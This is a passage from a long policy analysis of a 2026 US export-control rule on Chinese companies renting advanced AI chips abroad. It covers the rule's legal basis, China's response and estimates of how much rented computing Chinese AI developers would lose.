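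The two policies mostly fit together, because the program is meant for allies and other partners, while § 744.24 concerns Chinese customers. The exemption for companies with American headquarters supports the program by giving those companies an advantage over local competitors. The policies conflict when the foreign buyer wants to own the data center. If an American group sells a complete system to a Thai company, the chips need a license under the new five-country requirement, so one part of Commerce must approve a sale that another part is promoting.

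Sales of the H200 to China are harder to reconcile with the rule. Since January, a Chinese company that wants to buy 2,000 H200s for a data center in China has been able to get case-by-case review from BIS. Since November, an operator in Johor has needed a license to rent the company the same number of H200s for a month, and BIS reviews that application case by case too. A company that buys the chips keeps them for as long as they work, and no one abroad can switch them off. A government worried mainly about what Chinese companies can compute would treat the rental more leniently than the sale.

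The policies make more sense for Blackwell chips, because BIS restricts their sale to China more tightly than their rental. Even with the H200, a Chinese company can rent chips below the threshold without a license, although buying a single one for use in China requires a license.

Fudan University's analysis, which predates the rule, suggests how the H200 sales and the restrictions could form one strategy. A complete cutoff would speed up China's efforts to replace American chips, while limited sales of less powerful ones would keep Chinese companies behind. On that reasoning, Washington would allow H200 sales and restrict the newer Blackwells wherever they are. But § 744.24 also covers rented H200s, so the strategy does not explain the whole rule. Money may explain some of the difference between how sales and rentals are treated, because the US government takes a payment on H200 sales to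 China but nothing from a rental in Johor.

Supporters of the rule see the same inconsistency but want to resolve it the other way. When John Moolenaar welcomed the rule, he said that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP. His wording does not rule out sales of the H200, which is no longer among the most advanced chips, but his committee had objected to those sales as well.

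### Identity checks and limits on large training runs

Some critics accept government regulation of remote access but want less of it. Tan, who expects some restriction will eventually be necessary, proposed starting with strict identity checks on companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, plus an audit whenever a customer rents more than a set amount of computing. BIS would examine license applications only for clusters large enough to train leading models. Ordinary Chinese retailers and game studios could keep renting, and compliance costs would fall on the few contracts that matter most.

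The November rule partly addresses critics' objections by setting a threshold and exempting recommendation systems. The disagreement is over where the threshold should be. Tan noted that the 2,300 Blackwell chips INF Tech rented were enough to adapt a leading model but "orders of magnitude fewer" than the startup would need to train a new one. Those chips would exceed the November threshold several times over, so by Tan's standard BIS set it far too low.

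But Tan's standard may be too generous. The same 2,300 chips would have about two and a half times the computing power of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024. That is far less than the largest developers now use, but enough to train a useful model from scratch. A threshold that exempted INF Tech would limit China's most advanced work but not the tier below it.

A limit on the computation used in a training run, rather than on the number of chips, would avoid one weakness of TPP, which doesn't reflect how long a customer rents the chips. Providers already bill by the hour, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million hours on an H100 at full speed, so a provider could report any customer whose total approached that figure without having to look at the customer's code. But the customer could divide the run among several providers. The limit would also have to exclude time spent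 answering users' requests, or a popular chatbot would reach it without any training. To distinguish training from answering requests, the provider would need to examine what its customers were doing. Tan says that cloud providers have the technical means to do this but generally say that they don't do it, partly to protect customers' privacy.

Identity checks can also fail, because shell companies can hide who owns a customer and a customer can develop military ties after it is checked. BIS avoided judging each company's intentions by covering every company with a Chinese parent, but it still depends on operators to find out who the parent is. This broad coverage also means that, once the data center exceeds the threshold, the rule applies to a video game maker just as it does to a military supplier.

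The critics have a better case against the five-country requirement, which applies even to a single server for a Japanese bank. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, raised a similar objection to the worldwide proposal in March. According to Fudan University, he thought the proposal could help keep the technology from spreading, but he called its license requirements "overly broad" and worried that the administration wanted them as leverage over allies. The November rule is much narrower, but in the five countries it still makes buyers with no Chinese connection apply for a license because others might smuggle.

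### China's response and the Shenzhen meeting

The day after the rule's release, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for applying American law to conduct in other countries. Guo said the United States was interfering in normal trade between China and third countries and harming Chinese companies, and promised "necessary steps" in response.

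The Commerce Ministry, which would impose most trade countermeasures, was more specific about when it would act. It said China would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[ed] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In the same statement, the ministry asked Washington to return to consultation, which left room for the two presidents to talk first. Both ministries said the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed.

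Trump arrived in Shenzhen on November 18, and Xi broke with decades of precedent by meeting him at the airport. They held talks on November 19, the day the rule took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department BIS had named as an author of the rule, sat beside Trump. According to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI and drug control, and quoted Xi as saying that the two sides should manage disagreements "to prevent conflicts from escalating". Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge.

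The friendly tone of the summit did not change the rule. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on disagreements within the Trump administration. That view gives Xi a reason to stay on good terms with Trump and direct his complaints at the US departments.

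As late as November 26, Stan described China's countermeasures as a threat. Critics have a recent precedent for taking that threat seriously. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, though Tan notes that American tariffs also contributed. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's supply of the kind of magnets American weapons manufacturers need, so retaliation could harm the military that the rule is meant to protect.

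China could also retaliate without announcing anything new. Its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was due to expire in late November, and it is not clear from early coverage whether China renewed the suspension. The wider trade truce comes up for extension on January 10, nine days before comments on the rule close and more than a month before existing data centers need their licenses. BIS can still amend the rule then, so the administration could offer to relax it in exchange for minerals.

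## Whether the Commerce Department has the legal power

If BIS lacked the power to issue the November rule, a court could strike the rule down even if there were good reasons for it. Most of the evidence that BIS lacked this power comes from the agency's own statements to companies, from 2009 onward, that renting out computing power was not an export.

### What BIS told companies in 2009 and 2014

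In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied in January with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the regulations to the facts a company describes. It concluded that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

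The EAR control goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a server receives none of them. The chip and the provider's programs stay in the building. The customer uploads its own data, downloads its own results, and learns nothing about how to make a chip. The provider would be exporting if it also sent the customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual. BIS added that a provider is not normally the exporter of what the customer downloads, and need not ask about the customer's nationality.

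Five years later, another company asked about online stores whose customers run a program on the seller's server without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed its earlier reasoning in *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) and found no export of software, even if a foreign government used restricted encryption software this way. A third opinion, from 2011, took the same approach to remote access. Companies widely relied on all three, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

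The 2009 opinion is narrower than people often assume, because BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. The company had described customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" on a provider's machines, which is very different from leasing 10,000 chips to one AI developer for three years. BIS also said that an American who knowingly helps a foreign missile or chemical weapons program may need a license even for a service that involves no item under the EAR.

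The passage most useful to the government today concerns a license exception that let companies export computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS said the condition still applied if the buyer used the computer to provide a cloud service, unless nobody could tell which machine a given user was on. So in 2009, BIS already thought it could restrict remote access by attaching a condition to the export of the hardware. The November rule does something similar on a much larger scale.

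### The doubts before the rule

When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it wrote that it was "concerned regarding the potential for China to use IaaS solutions" (infrastructure as a service, or rented computing) to undermine them. It was still considering how to respond. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* reasonably reads this as an acknowledgment that the chip rules did not then cover renting. But the statement is evidence of what the regulations covered, and BIS can change its regulations as far as the statute behind them, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows.

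The AI Diffusion Rule used its control on model weights to get around the problem. According to the same article, the rule presumed that certain rentals would lead to an unauthorized export of weights, which gave BIS an actual transmission to regulate.

When the August draft became known, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie was among those who doubted that BIS could control remote access without new legislation. The technology site Gear Live reported one attorney's view that Commerce had traditionally regulated goods in transit rather than access, and summarized it as "a remote login is not a shipment". This is right about Commerce's past practice, but it was premature as a prediction about the rule, because BIS's authority depends on which action the rule regulates.

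Commerce had taken a much broader view of its powers two months earlier. On June 12, 2026, it sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could use two of the company's models, Mythos and Fable. The letter treated access to a model over a network as a "release" under the export laws. Mayer Brown called this novel and contrasted it with the three advisory opinions.

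Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to vacate the order, which had led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. A ruling on that claim might have settled part of the dispute over remote access. But Legion dropped the case in July, after the government let Anthropic restore access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

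### A license for the chip instead of the rental

The Export Control Reform Act gives the government power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under American jurisdiction. It separately gives the government power over what Americans do to support weapons of mass destruction and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Renting out computing power to an ordinary company is not listed under either power. But the act also requires Commerce to keep a list of end uses that threaten national security, and BIS has long required licenses based on how the buyer will use an item.

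The November rule fits that scheme by treating the chip as the controlled item, its shipment as the controlled act, and the planned rental as the end use. BIS therefore does not have to claim that remote access from China is an export.

Other end-use controls work the same way. BIS can stop a company from shipping an ordinary pump to a chemical weapons plant, although running a pump is not an export and BIS has no general power over factories abroad. It would be odd if BIS could consider every use of a chip except remote access, the use that worries it most. The objection that a login is not a shipment therefore does not defeat controls on new shipments.

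Opponents could still argue that the department is using a rule on goods to regulate a large service industry. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. The government would reply that export controls concern national security, where Congress usually intends to give the executive more discretion. That reply does not always succeed. In February 2026 the Court held that a statute on international emergencies did not authorize the president's tariffs. Still, Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act specifically to control where sensitive items go and what people do with them, so a rule on chip shipments has a much stronger legal basis than those tariffs had.

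### Chips that are already abroad

The argument is harder for BIS to make when the chips are already in the foreign country. Suppose Tebrau Cloud, the hypothetical Malaysian operator, rents more of its installed servers to Chinese companies and passes the threshold of 12 million TPP. No chip crosses a border, so BIS has to call the new rental an in-country transfer.

The statute gives BIS some support. In 2018 Congress defined an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, so this broad definition does not rest on BIS's regulations alone. The end use of a server has arguably changed if it ranked products for a Japanese shop last month and trains a Chinese language model this month.

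Tebrau could answer that it is still the end user, because it owns and runs the server, and that the end use is still renting out computing power. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item. A tenant in Shenzhen uses the server but, by BIS's reasoning in 2009, receives nothing. The word "transfer" also suggests that something passes from one party to another.

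BIS's reading would also let it, in principle, require a license for nearly any rental of an American chip abroad. A cloud provider may reassign a chip from one customer to another many times a day, and if each new tenant is a new end user, each reassignment is an in-country transfer. The 2009 opinion would then have little application to foreign data centers. BIS avoids this result in practice by looking at the data center as a whole and requiring a license only when the Chinese total passes the threshold. An agency may require licenses for some transfers and not others, but the threshold doesn't justify treating a server rental as a transfer.

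A narrower reading would rest on end use alone. Supplying Chinese companies with enough computing to train advanced models could count as a different use of a data center from general rental, even if no single login changes the data center's use. This is probably BIS's best argument, because it fits the statute's words without treating every customer as an end user and keeps the 2009 opinion's treatment of small rentals. A court could accept it, though the opposing reading is also reasonable.

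### The 90-day demand

Some operators were already above the threshold when the rule appeared. For example, an operator might have rented 2,000 H100s to the same Chinese developer under the same contract since 2025. To continue, it must obtain a license under § 744.24(b)(3) by about February 17, 2027, even though it has shipped nothing since the rule took effect and neither the use nor the user has changed.

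This is the legally weakest part of the rule. An export license permits someone to export, reexport or transfer an item, and it is unclear which of these the operator would be asking to do. BIS could argue that the first transfer occurred when the rental began, but the rule did not exist then. It could also point to a clause in the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce take other actions necessary to carry out the statute. Courts tend to read such clauses as helping an agency use its existing powers, so they are a poor basis for a new one.

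The threat to restrict future shipments to an operator is easier to defend than the demand itself, because BIS clearly has that power. On this reading, the demand is mainly a warning about later orders, and an operator that plans to run its present chips until they wear out has the most reason to challenge it.

Commerce's May guidance on the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had or to cut off servicing, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Six months later, BIS went further and required a license from operators that had only rented chips to such companies.

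### Were the earlier rentals legal?

In the November rule, BIS also made a series of assertions, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable," about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators and their suppliers could face penalties over those deployments. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil penalty case, a period that covers most of the Southeast Asian building boom.

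BIS could argue that the older license requirement covers some of these deployments, because the rule describes that requirement as covering chips exported "for" companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Suppose a Singaporean company ordered 5,000 chips only after a Chinese developer had leased the whole building, chosen the hardware and sent its own engineers to run it. BIS could say that the chips were exported for the developer and that the Singaporean company was an intermediary. The argument would be weak against a cloud provider that bought chips for the general market and later found Chinese customers.

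The advisory opinions, in which BIS told providers that renting was not subject to the EAR, count against this, as does its 2023 statement that it was still considering a response. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that before November, US export controls did not stop data centers from providing remote access to places where the chips themselves would have needed a license. The government acted in line with that view, and Commerce brought no public case against the companies renting out the servers even after the White House complaint about Thailand in July.

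The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that the May guidance suggested American companies had illicitly sold chips to Chinese ones. Suspicion about past sales has a better basis than suspicion about past rentals. Sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had required a license since 2023, but no comparable rule covered ordinary commercial rentals.

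A statement in the explanatory part of a new rule does not change what the regulations required in 2025. US courts are also reluctant to let an agency punish a company that could not have learned from the published rules that its conduct was illegal. And the Supreme Court held in 1988 that an agency cannot make a rule retroactive unless Congress expressly allows it. BIS would reply that it is explaining an old requirement, not making a retroactive rule. That argument might succeed for a data center built to one Chinese tenant's order, but the companies have the better case for most rentals. These arguments do not protect anyone who lied about where chips were going or knowingly served a military user, because other provisions already covered both.

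The assertions may matter more in negotiations than in court. To get a license by February, an operator has to describe its Chinese customers and what they rent, which gives BIS a record of business it may consider unlawful. Some operators may prefer to end the contracts quietly rather than apply.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove most of these doubts by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the new power would cover foreigners who use items subject to the EAR through the internet or a cloud service.

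Under the bill, BIS could require a license for remote access itself. It would no longer need to find a shipment or a change of use, so it could regulate a contract that has run unchanged since 2025. It could also control the rental of chips in Virginia, which the November rule does not cover. BIS would still have to write regulations saying which users, chips and uses required a license, because the bill would not ban anything by itself.

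The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. According to Gear Live, John Moolenaar said that it "makes it clear that cloud compute is subject to U.S. export control law". The Senate has not passed its version. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and supporters would then have to introduce it again and win a second vote in the House.

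Opponents of the rule can cite the bill as evidence against BIS's authority. Mayer Brown argued in June that the bill's existence "reflects a legislative judgment" that BIS needed more authority to control remote access. If BIS already had that authority, the bill that 369 House members voted for was unnecessary. But one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and the Supreme Court has often warned against drawing conclusions from bills that did not become law. Members may also vote for a bill to settle a doubt, as Moolenaar's wording suggests. The argument was strongest against the June letter, which treated access as the controlled act. It has some force against the 90-day demand and very little against a license requirement for new shipments.

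### What a lawsuit would turn on

Companies usually challenge federal regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act. That law requires agencies to consult the public before issuing most rules, and lets courts set aside rules that are arbitrary or poorly explained. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from both provisions. BIS could therefore put the November rule into force three days after making it public. The exemption also means that some of the most natural complaints, such as that BIS gave no reason for choosing 12 million TPP or no evidence about Brazil, would probably fail in court even if they were correct.

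Challengers can still bring claims under the Constitution and claims that BIS acted wholly outside its powers, known as *ultra vires* claims. *Ultra vires* claims must meet a strict standard. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington heard one from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The company argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow BIS to list companies for human rights abuses. The court considered the claim despite the exemption, but held that the company had to show an obvious and extreme violation of the statute, and refused to suspend the listing. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

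Under that standard, a company would need more than the better reading of the statute to win. A challenge to the license requirement for new shipments would almost certainly lose. A challenge to the treatment of new rentals as in-country transfers would probably also lose, because BIS can point to the words "end use" in the statute. A challenge to the 90-day demand has the best chance, because the demand involves no evident act for BIS to license. Even then, a judge might decide that an operator has not been harmed until BIS restricts its next shipment.

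A company would have a better chance as a defendant. If the Justice Department prosecuted an operator for continuing an old rental without a license, the court would have to decide whether any valid rule required one. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the operator broke the law willfully, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions would help the defense. The government can avoid testing its authority in court by choosing cases that also involve smuggling or false documents.

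Few of the companies affected are well placed to sue. The operators are mostly foreign, and they depend on BIS for licenses and on Nvidia for chips. Their Chinese tenants would struggle to get sympathy from an American judge in a national security case. The government could also end a suit by granting the plaintiff a license, much as restoring Anthropic's models ended Legion's suit. No lawsuit against the November rule seems to have been reported by early December. One would most likely come after February 17, when BIS will have to either act against operators that carried on without a license or let them continue.

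## How much computing power Chinese companies rent, and what losing it would cost them

No court has blocked the November rule, so its effect on Chinese AI depends first on how much rented computing it covers. No government or company publishes the total. Estimates come from trade statistics, think tanks' models and press reports of individual contracts, and some are much more reliable than others.

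Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. A B200 has about 2.3 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100, so 1,000 B200s count as roughly 2,300 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for software, so it overstates how well Huawei's chips perform in practice.

### Which companies rent, and on what terms

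ByteDance has the largest contract on public record. According to press reports collected by the Select Committee on the CCP, ByteDance used Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. The project cost more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware that Aolani reportedly owned beforehand. A company that small is unlikely to have placed such an order without a committed tenant.

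According to Tan, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. That would be about $3 an hour per chip if the contract runs three years, or $1.80 if it runs five. Nobody has published how many chips Alibaba uses for training in Southeast Asia.

| Renter | Provider or location | Reported chips | H100-equivalents | Multiple of the 12 million TPP threshold |
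|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | 36,000 B200s | about 82,000 | 108 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | about 34,000 | 45 |
| INF Tech | A data center in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells (counted as B200s) | about 5,200 | 7 |
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |

The three contracts with known sizes total about 121,000 H100-equivalents. Journalists revealed them, so they are probably larger or more newsworthy than the typical contract.

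Tan's article also reports that large American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. This figure does not measure what Chinese companies spend on renting. Their contracts cover "much of this compute", but Tan does not give the share. The contracts run for five to seven years, so some Chinese companies expected to go on renting into the 2030s.

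Company accounts show that DayOne, a Singaporean data center company expanding in Johor, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance. Its two largest customers together provided 84.3%, according to Hwang (2026) in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24. These figures are good evidence that some operators depend on very few tenants, but they don't reliably indicate how much of the business involves AI chips, because data center companies also rent out space for ordinary servers.

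### Estimates of the total

The most detailed estimate comes from an October 2026 Institute for Progress report. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (Jeong, 2026), another iNews24 article, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of it. The institute estimated that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power by renting Nvidia chips abroad and another 22% from smuggled chips. If the trend before the rule had continued, their total computing power would have grown from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million.

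The South China Morning Post had published the same two figures for rented capacity in October, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Both sets of figures probably come from the same report, so the newspaper's do not confirm the institute's estimate. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 1 million is 22% of 4.6 million, not 24%, though rounding could explain the difference.

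The headline figure of 46% is too low as a measure of dependence on Nvidia, because it includes rented and smuggled chips but omits the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought legally.

The rule threatens Chinese companies' planned growth in computing power more than the computing power they already use. Rented chips were projected to supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that these companies would add in 2027, or 43% of the growth. That would have raised the rented share of their total computing power to 32%.

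Other estimates make the institute's figure for 2026 plausible but don't confirm it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from around May 2026, starts with all the AI chips sold between 2022 and 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not provide cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting the chips set aside for leading American AI developers leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. If Chinese companies rent 1 million, they use about a ninth of those chips, a large but possible share.

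ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Chinese access, including remote access, at about an eighth of the same 20 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 million. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI imply that about 1.9 million were inside China at the end of 2025, which would leave about 600,000 rented. That figure combines two groups' assumptions, so a modest error in either total would change it a great deal. A rise from about 600,000 to 1 million during 2026 would still be plausible.

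The known contracts cover about 12% of the institute's estimate of 1 million. Either most renting is in contracts that no journalist has found, or the estimate is too high. The news reports give no ranges for their figures, and the true number could easily be 50% lower or higher.

### Smuggled chips and licensed ones

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025, based on indictments and investigative reporting. With an allowance for undetected smuggling, its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power, and its 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

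Trade statistics provide separate evidence. Juniewicz reports for Epoch AI, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Nanos and colleagues find a similar gap for Taiwan, with Chinese customs recording 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded sending to China. Taiwan lists the country to which it ships, and China lists the country where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears in China's count but not in Taiwan's.

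The gap includes ordinary servers, which nobody needs to smuggle. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues put the 2026 trade at $11 billion or more. They also say that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. The Institute for Progress's 22% comes to about 1 million. The two estimates are close, which is some reason to trust them, although the 1.5-gigawatt figure relies on private data.

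Licensed chips are the other foreign supply inside China. Beijing has reportedly approved 400,000 or more H200s for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Chinese cloud providers have ordered hundreds of thousands more, according to reports that the House committee cited. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the approved chips alone would provide more than three times the computing power of the three known rental contracts. The number that have arrived is not public. In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations warned that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

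### What Huawei can make

Chinese chips could replace rented ones only if factories could make enough. The House committee cited an American estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips of roughly H100 class in 2025. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, reports that the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 155,000 to 400,000 H100s at about 2.5 H100s per B300. The Institute for Progress puts American production at 6.89 million B300s, about 43 times the top of Huawei's range.

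Even 400,000 H100-equivalents would cover only about two fifths of what Chinese companies now rent, and less than a quarter of the growth in renting the institute had expected for 2027. Chinese companies were also already going to use Huawei's chips, so those chips are not spare.

Some of Huawei's past output also relied on foreign manufacturing. The House committee reported that TSMC made nearly three million computing dies, the silicon at the center of a processor, for a Chinese design company that passed them to Huawei. Factories in China cannot easily replace that supply, and China produces almost none of the high-bandwidth memory that each processor needs. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei will not close the gap with Nvidia this decade even if it keeps to its published plans. Huawei's main long-term technique, stacking layers of circuits, will not reach an Ascend chip until 2030, two years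 after Nvidia expects to ship something similar.

The estimates of Huawei's output are hard to reconcile with the estimates of China's total computing power. Excluding rented and smuggled chips from the estimated total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents leaves about 2.5 million. Huawei's production in 2025 and 2026 would account for at most 600,000. Nearly 2 million would have to come from licensed H200s, Nvidia chips bought before the controls tightened, other Chinese designers' chips and Huawei's older stock. If those sources did not provide that many, the 4.6 million estimate is too high, and rented chips make up more than a quarter of the true total.

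### Training, serving users or ranking videos

The rule's effect depends on how many chips Chinese companies rent and what they use them for. A large training run needs thousands of linked chips in one place, so it almost always exceeds the threshold. Answering users' requests takes only a few chips per request, so a company can spread that work over many small sites. The rule exempts recommendation systems.

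Most of the public evidence is about training, including the House committee's finding that Chinese companies kept domestic chips mainly for lighter work. The White House official who accused Moonshot in July alleged that it had trained Kimi K3 on the servers in Thailand, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026). Moonshot thinks that without foreign computing, the time between its major models would grow from six months to more than a year, according to Jeong.

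Chinese companies would most naturally use a data center in Southeast Asia to serve nearby users outside China, because short distances make a service faster. Chinese law also restricts the export of personal data, which discourages companies from serving users in China from Johor. But a Chinese model can run there without a Chinese tenant. In a Fortune opinion article, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American cloud infrastructure gives Chinese models "a platform to spread". Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so an American or Malaysian company can download a model and offer it to its own customers. No Chinese company then uses the chips, so § 744.24 does not apply. The developer keeps its influence, though it loses income from its own service.

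ByteDance is the most important case, because its 36,000 B200s in Malaysia make up two thirds of the computing power in the three known contracts. It is also the hardest to judge, because it runs both a very large recommendation business and one of China's leading AI laboratories, and it has not published how it uses the chips. If they mainly rank videos for TikTok, most of the publicly known capacity falls outside the rule.

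Rented chips could be a convenience or the main support of China's most advanced work, depending on how many of them are used to train models. Suppose Chinese companies rent 1.1 million of their 4.6 million H100-equivalents abroad and use 30% of the total, or about 1.4 million, for training. Rented chips would then supply more than half of all Chinese training compute if 70% of them train models, but only about a sixth if 20% do.

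The House committee's evidence favors the higher figure, but the committee wanted renting banned and relied largely on press reports about a few well-known models. Training runs attract more attention from reporters and officials than clusters that rank videos do.

### How much the rule could remove

The end of 2027 is a reasonable date for estimating the rule's effect, because by then the February deadline will have passed and the rule will have affected a year of new construction. The high case below uses the Institute for Progress's projection for that date. The low case assumes that, without the rule, renting would have grown only half as much as in the high case, with everything else unchanged.

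| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad without the rule, in H100-equivalents | 1.9 million | 2.8 million |
| All Chinese AI computing without the rule | 7.9 million | 8.8 million |
| Share of rented capacity that needs a license | 50% | 85% |
| Share of that capacity left without a license | 50% | 90% |
| Share of the loss that companies cannot replace | 60% | 90% |
| Computing removed | 0.29 million | 1.9 million |
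| Share of all Chinese AI computing removed | about 4% | about 22% |

Only the institute's totals come from a published estimate, and the three percentages are judgments. In the low case, half of the rented capacity needs no license because it runs recommendation systems, is in the United States or is at sites below the threshold. In the high case, most of the rented capacity trains or runs large models in big foreign clusters.

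No licensing record exists under § 744.24, so the share of capacity that BIS would approve is an assumption. BIS could approve half, as its case-by-case standard would allow, or almost none. Operators that give up Chinese tenants without applying for a license count as unlicensed here. Chinese companies might replace lost capacity by moving work to American data centers or by using H200s and Huawei chips that they would not otherwise have obtained. Both cases assume that operators obey the rule, and evasion would reduce the loss.

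The loss would be 32% at most, even if every rented chip disappeared and nothing replaced it. Of the assumptions behind the range, the one about licensing affects the estimate most, and it is the only one the US government can change at will. If BIS and the operators were as strict in the low case as in the high case, the loss would rise from about 4% to 6.5%.

The rule would slow the growth of Chinese computing power but not reverse it. The institute projects that the total would nearly double in a year without the rule. At that rate, a 22% loss would set it back by four to five months, and a 4% loss by less than one month. Even with the 22% loss, Chinese companies would end 2027 with about 6.9 million H100-equivalents, 50% more than a year earlier.

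Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) offers a rough check on the 22% figure. The research firm modeled strict enforcement against renting and smuggling, combined with an end to H200 sales. In that scenario, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power doubles from six to twelve in 2027. If the American total stays the same, that halves Chinese companies' computing power. Rhodium's more permissive scenario peaks at a ratio of seven in the same year, and on the same assumption, strict enforcement leaves Chinese companies with about 42% less computing power than they would have in that scenario. Restrictions on renting alone should remove a good deal less than all three measures together, and 22% is consistent with that.

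Losing computing power does not delay models in proportion. Ahmed (2026) reports in the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind their competitors. Parekh puts the earlier gap at three to six months. Both writers include the effect of American companies' efforts to stop distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one), so losing rented chips can explain only part of the nine months.

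The loss would also affect some companies more than others. Alibaba and ByteDance own data centers and can buy licensed H200s, and Alibaba can also design chips. Moonshot has far fewer alternatives, so a national loss of 10% could deprive it of most of its training capacity.

### What Chinese companies have done since August

Chinese companies tried to rent more before the rule arrived. According to Hwang, Reuters reported on November 12 that large cloud providers and AI developers were looking for Nvidia capacity abroad. New contracts helped them little, because the 90-day period covered only chips already running when the rule took effect.

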